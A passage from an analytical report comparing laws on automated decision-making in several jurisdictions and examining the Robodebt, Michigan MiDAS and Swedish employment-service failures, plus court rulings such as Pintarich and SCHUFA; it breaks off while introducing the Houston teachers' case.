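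For at least five years after each decision, the authority must be able to show which processing rules it used to decide the case and at which stages a person took part. It must keep the approved documents and the deployment decision for at least five years after it stops using the procedure, counting from the start of the next calendar year. An agency that stops using the procedure in June 2030 would have to keep them until at least the end of 2035.

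The claimant who asks in June about her April decision would benefit from the five-year duty, which covers the rules and the human steps. But the duty does not specifically cover the payroll record that showed 1,040, so the reviewer would also need the agency's ordinary case files.

### Whether punishment helps

Under Finland's constitution, civil servants are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions, and anyone harmed by an unlawful act can request damages and the punishment of the civil servant responsible. The 2023 legislation extends civil servants' criminal liability to other public employees who carry out the duties relating to automated decisions, except that a court cannot remove those employees from office.

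The legal scholar Hanne Hirvonen, who examined the Finnish bill, uses safety research from aviation, medicine and railways to criticise this reliance on sanctions. Serious accidents usually have several causes, and investigators looking for somebody to punish may stop when they find one. People who fear punishment also keep quiet about mistakes. In one study of British train companies, a culture of blame made front-line staff reluctant to report incidents directly to their superiors.

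For example, a tester at the benefit agency might realise that she approved software with the earnings limit set 100 too low. The agency would need her to report it the same day, before more payments stop. But the law requires a record of the error, which could become evidence against her.

Hirvonen's alternative is a "just culture", in which staff can report ordinary errors without punishment but still answer for deliberate or grossly careless acts. EU aviation law already protects people who report safety incidents in roughly this way. Hirvonen does not argue for abolishing personal accountability, and points out that clear duties protect officials from unfair blame. If only serious misconduct is prosecuted, the Finnish law may conflict little with a just culture. Hirvonen also suspects that personal liability could remain mostly symbolic, because so many people contribute to an automated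 system that it is hard to prove who caused the harm.

This seems right, although the evidence comes from fields where failures are easier to see than a wrongly stopped benefit. Finland could keep its named officials, so that outsiders have someone to question, and also protect anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake.

### The EU's prohibition with exceptions

Finland needed legislation partly because of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces its three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if:

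- it is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards. Much of what a claimant in the EU can expect from a public authority therefore depends on her country's legislation. The Finnish acts use this exception.

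An organisation can base these decisions on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards.

Article 22 does not require anyone to test the software or approve its use. Article 35 of the GDPR partly makes up for this by requiring an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it begins extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions of this kind. In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and consider the risks to people and how to reduce them. It does not generally have to publish the assessment.

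### The Commission's proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes it as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The exceptions would have stayed much the same, but the one for contracts would have become easier to use, because a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a bank with enough staff to read its loan applications may struggle to show that it needs to automate the decisions.

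Drafts in the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, removed this change during 2026. The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The change could still return in those talks, but Article 22 stays in force unless the three institutions agree on a new version.

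### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

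A lender, for example, can now automate a significant decision on the basis of its legitimate interests, where it previously needed a contract, a law or explicit consent. If the decision uses sensitive data, the lender still needs the person's explicit consent, unless there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An organisation cannot automate a significant decision if it processes the data on the basis of the new "recognised legitimate interests", such as crime prevention and responding to emergencies.

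In exchange, the organisation must provide four safeguards, which the amended law sets out in its chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*. The ICO explains what each involves in its draft guidance.

1. The organisation must give people information about the decision. A general privacy notice is not enough, because the person needs to know what influenced her own outcome. A loan applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified.
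2. It must let people make representations, which means giving their view of the decision and supplying anything the organisation missed.
3. It must let people obtain human intervention. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, suitable training, and access to the data the system used as well as the person's new evidence.
4. It must let people contest the decision, and tell them how.

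People will often use the last three rights at once by complaining. The organisation must act on the complaint without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex or the person has made several. A claimant who complained in April might wait until July, and none of the four safeguards requires the agency to keep paying her in the meantime. If she lives on the benefit, that omission could matter more to her than the quality of the explanation.

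All four safeguards also depend on the affected person acting on the information she gets. The ICO says spot checks cannot replace human intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the review. That protects claimants who complain, but not the 1,800 people who wrongly lost money at the benefit agency and never appealed, whom a spot check might have found. The ICO advises organisations to keep an audit trail and monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. The duty to carry out impact assessments also remains, but Articles 22A to 22D contain nothing like Finland's deployment decision or its duty to monitor correctness.

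With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that define when human involvement counts as meaningful and which decisions count as significant. They can also add safeguards, but they cannot amend the article that contains the existing four. The power over definitions may matter more, because if regulations treated a clerk's quick approval as meaningful involvement, decisions approved that way would no longer count as solely automated, and the organisation would not have to provide the safeguards.

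Separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies follow the same pattern, with an exemption. According to the government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, these bodies may withhold the safeguards for limited reasons, such as to protect national security or avoid obstructing an inquiry. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, so somebody who may know nothing about the decision gets a human review without having to request it.

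### Guidance that is still unfinished

Organisations have been able to use the new UK rules for ten months without final guidance. The ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Regulations requiring the regulator to write that code came into force on 12 May, according to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Burges Salmon. The firm expected the code before the end of the year. Ordinary guidance is not binding, but according to Arnold & Porter, courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and so will the regulator when it enforces the law.

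On 8 October the regulator also asked for evidence about AI agents, including how organisations log what agents do and who is responsible for them. Responses were due by 20 November and will feed into the code, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The Information Commission had replaced the ICO on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

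### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts more of its duties before the decision. It treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The provider of such a system must identify and reduce risks throughout its life, test it, and build it to record events automatically. Public bodies and some private ones must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it while it runs, though those people do not generally have to approve each case.

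After the decision, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. This minimum, a tenth of Finland's five-year period, would cover a request made two months after the decision but might not cover an appeal that takes a year.

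The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the act, so it is less clear whether the postponement affects it.

The AI Act would probably not help the claimant who lost her benefit in April. It is not meant to cover software like the benefit agency's, which only executes rules written entirely by people. An agency could make 100,000 wrong decisions with such software and still have none of the act's duties for high-risk systems. Finland's legislation, by contrast, sets detailed duties for systems that follow written rules and leaves little room for learned models.

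### Random checks in Germany

Germany's tax code lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by software unless something about the case gives them a reason to have an official handle it. A taxpayer can provide such a reason by writing in the return's free-text box that her case is unusual. A similar box would have let the woman with back pay explain her situation before the benefit agency decided.

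The code also sets minimum standards for the risk management software that sorts the returns. The software must send officials a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases to examine fully. Officials must also examine the cases that the software flags and be able to select others themselves. The tax authorities must regularly check whether the software is achieving its purpose.

Checking decisions at random can find mistakes that nobody has reported. If officials at the benefit agency checked a random 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions, they could expect to find about 20 wrong ones, including mistakes in claimants' favour if the sample also covered continued payments. The checks would directly prevent only a small share of the 2,000 errors. Their main use is to give officials a fair estimate of how often the software goes wrong and a chance to notice causes that several errors share.

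The authorities may keep the details of the risk software secret if publishing them could undermine uniform and lawful taxation. This is understandable for a system meant to catch tax evasion, but it means taxpayers must rely on the officials' own checks far more than a reader of a Finnish deployment decision does.

### Canada's graded duties

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement to require by estimating how much harm a system could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that assists or replaces officials' judgement. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire, publishes the result and places the system at one of four levels. The effects range from slight, brief and reversible at level I to very serious and permanent at level IV.

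Software may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Expert review is required from level II up, and explanations must be fuller at higher levels. At every level, departments must tell people how to challenge a decision.

This is close to the cost comparison that favours checking only the cases where a mistake would be expensive. But the level is set for the whole system, even though the same mistake can harm some people more than others. The harm from losing a month's benefit may be brief and reversible for somebody with savings, but not for somebody who is evicted. The department also answers the questionnaire about its own project, which gives it a reason to choose a lower level, although publication lets outsiders object.

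### Appeals and dismissals in California

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply to larger private businesses, not public agencies. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing must tell people beforehand. If they ask, it must explain how the technology worked in their case and what the outcome was. The business must also assess the privacy risks in advance.

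In California, people can generally opt out of an automated decision, and the business must then decide their case another way. But the business can usually refuse if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Defenders of later review propose the same exchange of a human decision for a human appeal. However, the business chooses whether to make that exchange, and the person bears the burden of waiting.

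By contrast, the state's 2026 employment law, SB 947, requires a human check before an employer dismisses a worker on the basis of an automated system. There is a good case for an earlier check here, because an appeal may come too late for a worker who has already lost her wages and perhaps her health insurance.

### Where each law places the duties

| Law | Before use | At the decision | Afterwards |
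|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, public authorities | Written rules, checks, named officials, published deployment decision | An official considers anything that needs individual judgement | Notice, free human reconsideration in most cases, quality control, five years of traceability |
| EU, GDPR | Impact assessment; a contract, law or consent to rely on | No person needed if an exception applies | Human intervention, a chance to give a view and contest, or safeguards in national law |
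| UK, Articles 22A to 22D and related rules | Impact assessment; extra conditions for sensitive data | No person needed if the safeguards are in place | Information, representations, human intervention, a right to contest |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, testing, rights assessment by public bodies and some others | Human oversight and automatic logging | Logs for at least six months, explanation on request |
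| Germany, taxes | Standards for the risk software | Officials examine random, flagged and unusual cases | Regular review of the software; ordinary objection by the taxpayer |
| Canada, federal departments | Published impact assessment; expert review from level II | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Explanation and information about how to challenge |
| California, private employers and businesses | Risk assessment and notice | Opt-out, unless the business offers an appeal or another exception applies; human check before dismissal | Explanation on request, human appeal where offered |

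## Official inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

Laws can assign duties before and after an automated decision, but officials do not always carry them out. Official inquiries provide some of the best evidence of what happens when they don't, because investigators can demand internal documents and question the people who wrote them. Australia's inquiry into the Robodebt scheme obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Michigan re-examined thousands of fraud findings made by its unemployment software, and Sweden's employment service reviewed its own faulty decisions on jobseekers' benefits.

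### Robodebt: a year's wage divided by 26

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of its findings.

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had records only of what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole tax year. The department's software therefore divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period (26 for a full year). If the average was more than a person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated them as overpaid for the fortnight.

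The Australian tax year starts in July. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December and then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. In this invented example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the tax year.

| Amounts per fortnight, in A$ | July to December | January to June |
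|---|---|---|
| What she earned | 2,000 | 0 |
| What the average attributes to her | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 550 |
| Benefit the average would allow | None claimed | 125 |
| Supposed overpayment | 0 | 425 |

She owes nothing, but the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, and the department's 10 per cent penalty raises it to A$6,077.50. If her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the software would have spread her wages over July to December only and found no debt, but employers did not have to be that precise.

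Both figures in the calculation are correct. She earned nothing from January, and her employer paid her A$26,000, so checking the records for errors would not have helped her. The method works only for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits do not have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the commission, singles out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

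### A debt unless you could disprove it

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason for an official to look into a case. Officials examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

Under Robodebt, people had to explain the mismatch themselves online. If they did not reply or could not produce acceptable evidence, the software averaged their income and the department demanded repayment. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officials had previously handled in a year.

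The department asked about wages from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. The employer's annual figure was often correct, but anyone who logged on and confirmed it could get a debt because the software then averaged it.

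Many people never saw the letters, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to be the usual outcome. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission considered "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. That seems right, but the value of human involvement depends on what the humans would have done. Staff handled cases manually in one 2015 version of the scheme, which still treated the tax figure as sufficient when nobody replied. Officials in earlier years had protected people by asking employers for better evidence, whereas an official who merely approved the averaged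 figure would have added little.

### Legal advice that stopped nothing

The Department of Social Services was responsible for the law that the Department of Human Services applied. In late 2014, Social Services lawyers warned that averaging earnings might not be consistent with that law, which required the use of actual fortnightly earnings. Policy staff added that debts calculated from averages might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, and the social services minister agreed that the officials should develop the scheme further and work on the necessary changes.

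By 3 March, less than two weeks after he agreed, the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

People had therefore checked beforehand and reached the right answer, but nobody was obliged to act on it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they prepared the Cabinet submission.

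Officials also skipped routine checks. They launched the full online system without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on the people who would use them. They gave no welfare organisation a chance to comment on how the scheme would affect people. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same wages twice.

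### Reviewers who left the rule alone

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, had begun to look into the scheme. The Department of Social Services gave him a new opinion in which one of its own lawyers called averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no legal authority. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had since changed to address it.

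In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions that witnesses made to its investigators.

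Some people also appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. Several tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everybody else's income. It disagreed with the rulings but did not appeal, though an appeal could have produced a more authoritative ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily find them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read an important ruling from 2017.

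Robodebt worked in much the same way as the hypothetical benefit agency that corrects 200 errors after successful appeals and leaves 1,800 identical ones in place. Independent review was available after the decisions and was often correct. It failed because nobody was required to consider what a ruling in one case meant for the others.

In August 2018 a law firm told the Department of Social Services, in draft advice, that the department could not determine benefits by averaging tax office data. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. In 2019 two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated one of the debts to zero, hoping to end that case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averages alone could not establish a debt. The minister stopped the practice on 19 November,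 about five years after the first warning. The government settled the other case by consenting to a court declaration that matched the Solicitor-General's opinion.

### Refunds and compensation

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of those people. Carney puts the total at A$1.751 billion, including debts the government cancelled before anyone had paid them.

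People with averaged debts had started a class action on 19 November 2019, the day the minister stopped the practice. The government announced the refunds in 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of that case, and settled the class action that November. After an appeal over the amount, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. About 125,000 people will pay no tax on their compensation if parliament passes a planned law, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Before the latest settlement, the scheme had already cost the government A$565 million rather than saving money, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

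Money could not repair some of the harm. While the scheme was running, the press reported a young man's suicide, and the commission described people who felt like criminals because of the debts.

### What Australia had changed by late 2026

The commission made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. It asked the government to consider:

- a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine;
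- a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easily people can use the systems.

The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Three years later it had not enacted either of these two recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but little then happened until July 2026, when the government asked the Attorney-General to develop one. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no later stage.

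Australia has made more progress on its general system of review. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and its members must identify and report systemic problems, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* (2024). The tribunal also publishes significant decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals. Officials must now state in each proposal whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, and attach any legal advice on that question. If this rule had existed in 2015, the 2014 warning should have reached Cabinet.

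Carney tests the reforms by imagining a second Robodebt that is factually wrong but lawful. He thinks individuals would now have a reasonable way to correct their own cases, but doubts that the system could react quickly enough to errors on this scale. His concern is fair, since it took a court case about legality to end the original scheme. The most promising answer is the tribunal members' new duty to report systemic problems, though nobody has yet seen it work against a determined department.

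Recent events partly support the pessimists. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a study of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so. The article also describes a tool that has set funding levels for aged care since November 2025. Human assessors meet the applicant and enter the data, but they cannot override the result, even when someone whose health has worsened gets less support than before. The Senate has passed a bill that would let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026.

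Officials began suspending some of the most severe automated penalties for jobseekers in 2024 because of software errors and failures to apply the policy correctly. In October 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that these penalties would resume within days. The employment department had promised that a public servant would take part in every penalty decision, but welfare advocates said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

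### Michigan: fraud by default

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, rather than of owing money, as Robodebt's letters had. The agency launched the system, called MiDAS, in late 2013. According to Bridge Michigan, its designers meant it to find fraud and to operate without human oversight.

Claimants described the procedure in a lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. When a claim did not match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often to an account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or the answers fitted certain patterns, the software recorded a finding of fraud. It also sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, as Robodebt did over a year, which created false mismatches.

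A mismatch may show that somebody received too much, but fraud under Michigan law also requires intent. Failing to answer a questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent. Michigan's penalties were much harsher than Australia's 10 per cent. The state could demand the benefits back plus up to four times the amount, so someone who had received $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. It could also take money from wages and tax refunds.

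MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined some of these cases and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. A very small check would have exposed the problem. If officials had reviewed the files for 20 findings from the first month by hand, they could have expected about 19 to be wrong.

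The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported a lower reversal rate in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It said it was working through about 28,000 cases and had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year. The earlier 93 per cent figure was for fully automated findings, whereas the later batch probably consisted mostly of findings that a person had reviewed, for which Crootof and colleagues give an error rate of 44 per cent. If about 7 per cent of the batch were fully automated findings, the overall rate would be close to 47.5 per cent.

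The figures show that people at the agency approved a large number of false accusations, so adding a person to each decision would not have been enough. The error rate was half as high in cases that a person reviewed, but the review may not have caused the difference. Nobody assigned cases to reviewers at random, and the cases they received may have had stronger evidence of fraud.

The faults came to light mainly because claimants found lawyers. They sued in federal court in 2015, and in 2017 the state agreed to sweeping reforms of the system. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate claim by people whose money it had seized. It also chose a contractor to build a replacement system for $78 million. Compensation came seven to nine years after the state had taken the money.

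### Sweden: the letters that did not arrive

Staff at Sweden's Public Employment Service, Arbetsförmedlingen, noticed that their computer system was not producing letters to jobseekers that they had expected. They investigated and concluded that between 10 and 15 per cent of the system's decisions were probably wrong. Wills reports in *Sweden* that up to 70,000 people may have lost benefits as a result. When the public broadcaster SVT revealed the problem, it was unclear whether the agency could identify and correct the wrong decisions.

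Even a willing reviewer could not correct the wrong decisions if the agency could not tell which ones they were. But comparing the number of decisions with the number of letters each day might have revealed the fault much sooner, and nobody needed to read the law or the code to notice it.

The agency continued to automate, and its later record is better. Jobseekers in its programmes must report each month on what they have done to find work. In February 2020 the agency's automated process imposed 4,956 sanctions on people who had not submitted their report on time. Sweden's unemployment insurance inspectorate, IAF, examined 376 of these cases in *Arbetsförmedlingens automatiska beslut om sanktioner* (2020) and found that all 376 people had been required to report. If IAF chose the cases at random, this suggests that fewer than 0.8 per cent of the sanctions fell on people who were not required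 to report.

IAF judged that the process worked well overall but found sanctions that the rules did not support. Two years later, Arbetsförmedlingen won a good-practice award for its automated reviews of activity reports, according to WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022). Reviewing the reports took 116 full-time staff in 2020, whereas a fully manual review would have needed 163.

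### Why scandals are a biased sample

Few people outside Sweden have heard of the 2020 inspection, whereas Robodebt led to a royal commission, an anti-corruption inquiry and a large academic literature. Governments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so a system that pays the right people the right amount produces no hearings or sworn evidence.

This makes it hard to estimate how much prior scrutiny helps. Suppose investigators examine six scandals and find that in five of them the agency had skipped a legal review. That could happen in either of these worlds:

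| | Agencies that skipped the review | Scandals among them | Agencies that did the review | Scandals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review helps | 100 | 5 (5 per cent) | 100 | 1 (1 per cent) |
| Review makes no difference | 500 | 5 (1 per cent) | 100 | 1 (1 per cent) |

The scandals look the same in both cases, so only studying agencies that had no scandal would distinguish them. Hindsight is also a problem, because government lawyers express doubts about many projects, and those doubts look like clear warnings only after a project fails.

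The inquiries are stronger evidence about how a particular failure happened. The 2014 advice identified the same defect that the Solicitor-General confirmed five years later, and the documents show that officials left the advice out of the Cabinet proposal. This is enough to conclude, without a comparison group, that heeding the advice would have prevented these debts.

### Which check would have found which fault

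The three cases contain several different faults, and no single kind of scrutiny would have caught them all.

| Fault | What could have found it before launch | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging departed from the statute (Australia) | Legal review, which did find it | Tribunal rulings, then court cases |
| Averages did not match real fortnights (Australia) | Running the rule on old files with known payslips | Complaints and press reports |
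| The same wages counted twice (Australia) | Software tests with variant spellings of employers' names | Problems after launch |
| People did not receive or answer letters (Australia) | The pilots, had anyone acted on the results | Calls from debt collectors |
| Silence counted as fraud (Michigan) | Legal review, or a small sample checked by hand | Lawsuits and the state's re-examination |
| Missing letters (Sweden) | Comparing numbers of decisions and letters in a trial run | Staff noticed |
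| Former employers had closed or would not help (Australia) | Asking welfare organisations | Complaints |

Technical testing would have been most useful for catching the double-counted wages and the missing letters. It could easily have missed the averaging, because the code followed its specification.

The Australian department could have tested its method against real outcomes. It had years of files in which officials had established what people actually earned in each fortnight, so it could have averaged the wages in a few hundred of them and counted the false debts this produced. Officials had picked those files because an overpayment seemed likely, so the result would probably have understated the problem among everyone else, but it should still have been alarming.

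Some questions needed a lawyer, however good the software was. Australian officials do not seem to have asked what entitled them to add a 10 per cent penalty, or to send letters that sounded compulsory without using any of their legal powers to demand information. In Michigan, a lawyer could have pointed out that the software had no evidence of intent. But the Australian case shows that a legal review achieves little if the people running the project can ignore it. Finland's requirement that a named person check and approve each document as lawful might have helped in Australia, because somebody would have had to sign a statement that contradicted the 2014 legal advice.

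Complaints were most valuable for revealing problems that officials could not see in their own data, such as a former employer who had gone bankrupt, or one whom the claimant was too embarrassed to ask. Officials could probably have learned much of this by talking to a welfare organisation before launch, but complaints showed that the problems were happening and how many people they affected.

In Australia, the department launched the full online system in September 2016. By December, the main association of welfare organisations had written to the minister about the false averages, the penalties, the faulty website and the debt collectors. The government continued the averaging for almost three more years.

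## What courts and regulators have required when decisions were challenged

The Australian government stopped using income averaging only when it faced a court case it expected to lose. Courts and data protection regulators can demand evidence that a claimant cannot, and their rulings show what an organisation must be able to produce when someone contests an automated decision. The organisation sometimes argues first that it made no decision.

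### A tax letter that nobody had read

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a taxpayer who owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke to both men and typed details into a template, and a computer generated a letter from it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. The taxpayer showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. He believed he had saved about A$318,000 in interest.

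The officer had not read the letter. He had meant only to agree a date for paying the tax while the office considered the interest. He wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest. In 2016 the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest. The taxpayer argued that the office had already decided in 2014 and could not decide again.

All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant what the taxpayer thought it meant, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter did not express a decision. The taxpayer tried and failed to take the case to the High Court, according to Legalwise Seminars'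 *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that people usually make decisions in the way the majority described, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would regard what it did as a decision. A letter from the tax office answering a request that one of its officers was handling would pass that test, but a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. Kerr also pointed out that a court order is still a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended.

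Kerr's test seems much better suited to decisions made with no human present. Taken literally, the majority's test means that software decides nothing unless a statute provides otherwise, as some Australian statutes do. But the case was narrower, because an officer was dealing with the file and the computer misreported his conclusion. The taxpayer's lawyers also waited until the appeal to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The court refused to consider those arguments so late.

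Under the majority's test, the benefit agency might be able to disown a computer-generated letter confirming a claimant's payments. A legislature could prevent this by providing that the software's output counts as the agency's decision. Naming the officials who approved the software might not be enough, because the majority looked for a conclusion about the taxpayer's own request.

### When a credit score is the decision

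In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice considered a dispute about who had made a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down somebody with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

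The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe them one if it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had recommended the same result. According to Biber's summary in *Between Humans and Machines* (2024), the Advocate General reasoned that the score largely determines the outcome in advance, so the lender's own step is a formality.

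The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores almost every time. A lender that refuses 98% of low scorers clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60% might not. A credit agency therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores, and could require them by contract to report this.

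The ruling also limits what an organisation can achieve by adding a person to the process. Suppose the benefit agency bought fraud scores from a contractor, and an official approved each decision but stopped nearly every payment that scored above 0.8. The score could then count as the decision, and the contractor would need a legal basis for making it.

Regulators and courts have continued to apply these rules to credit checks. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting people's homes.

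### Teachers who could not check their scores

Knowing who made a decision does not help much if nobody can check the decision. The Houston school district rated teachers partly with software that compared their pupils' test progress with the average, and it used low scores as grounds for ending contracts. SAS, the software company that calculated the scores, kept its code secret, even from the district. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

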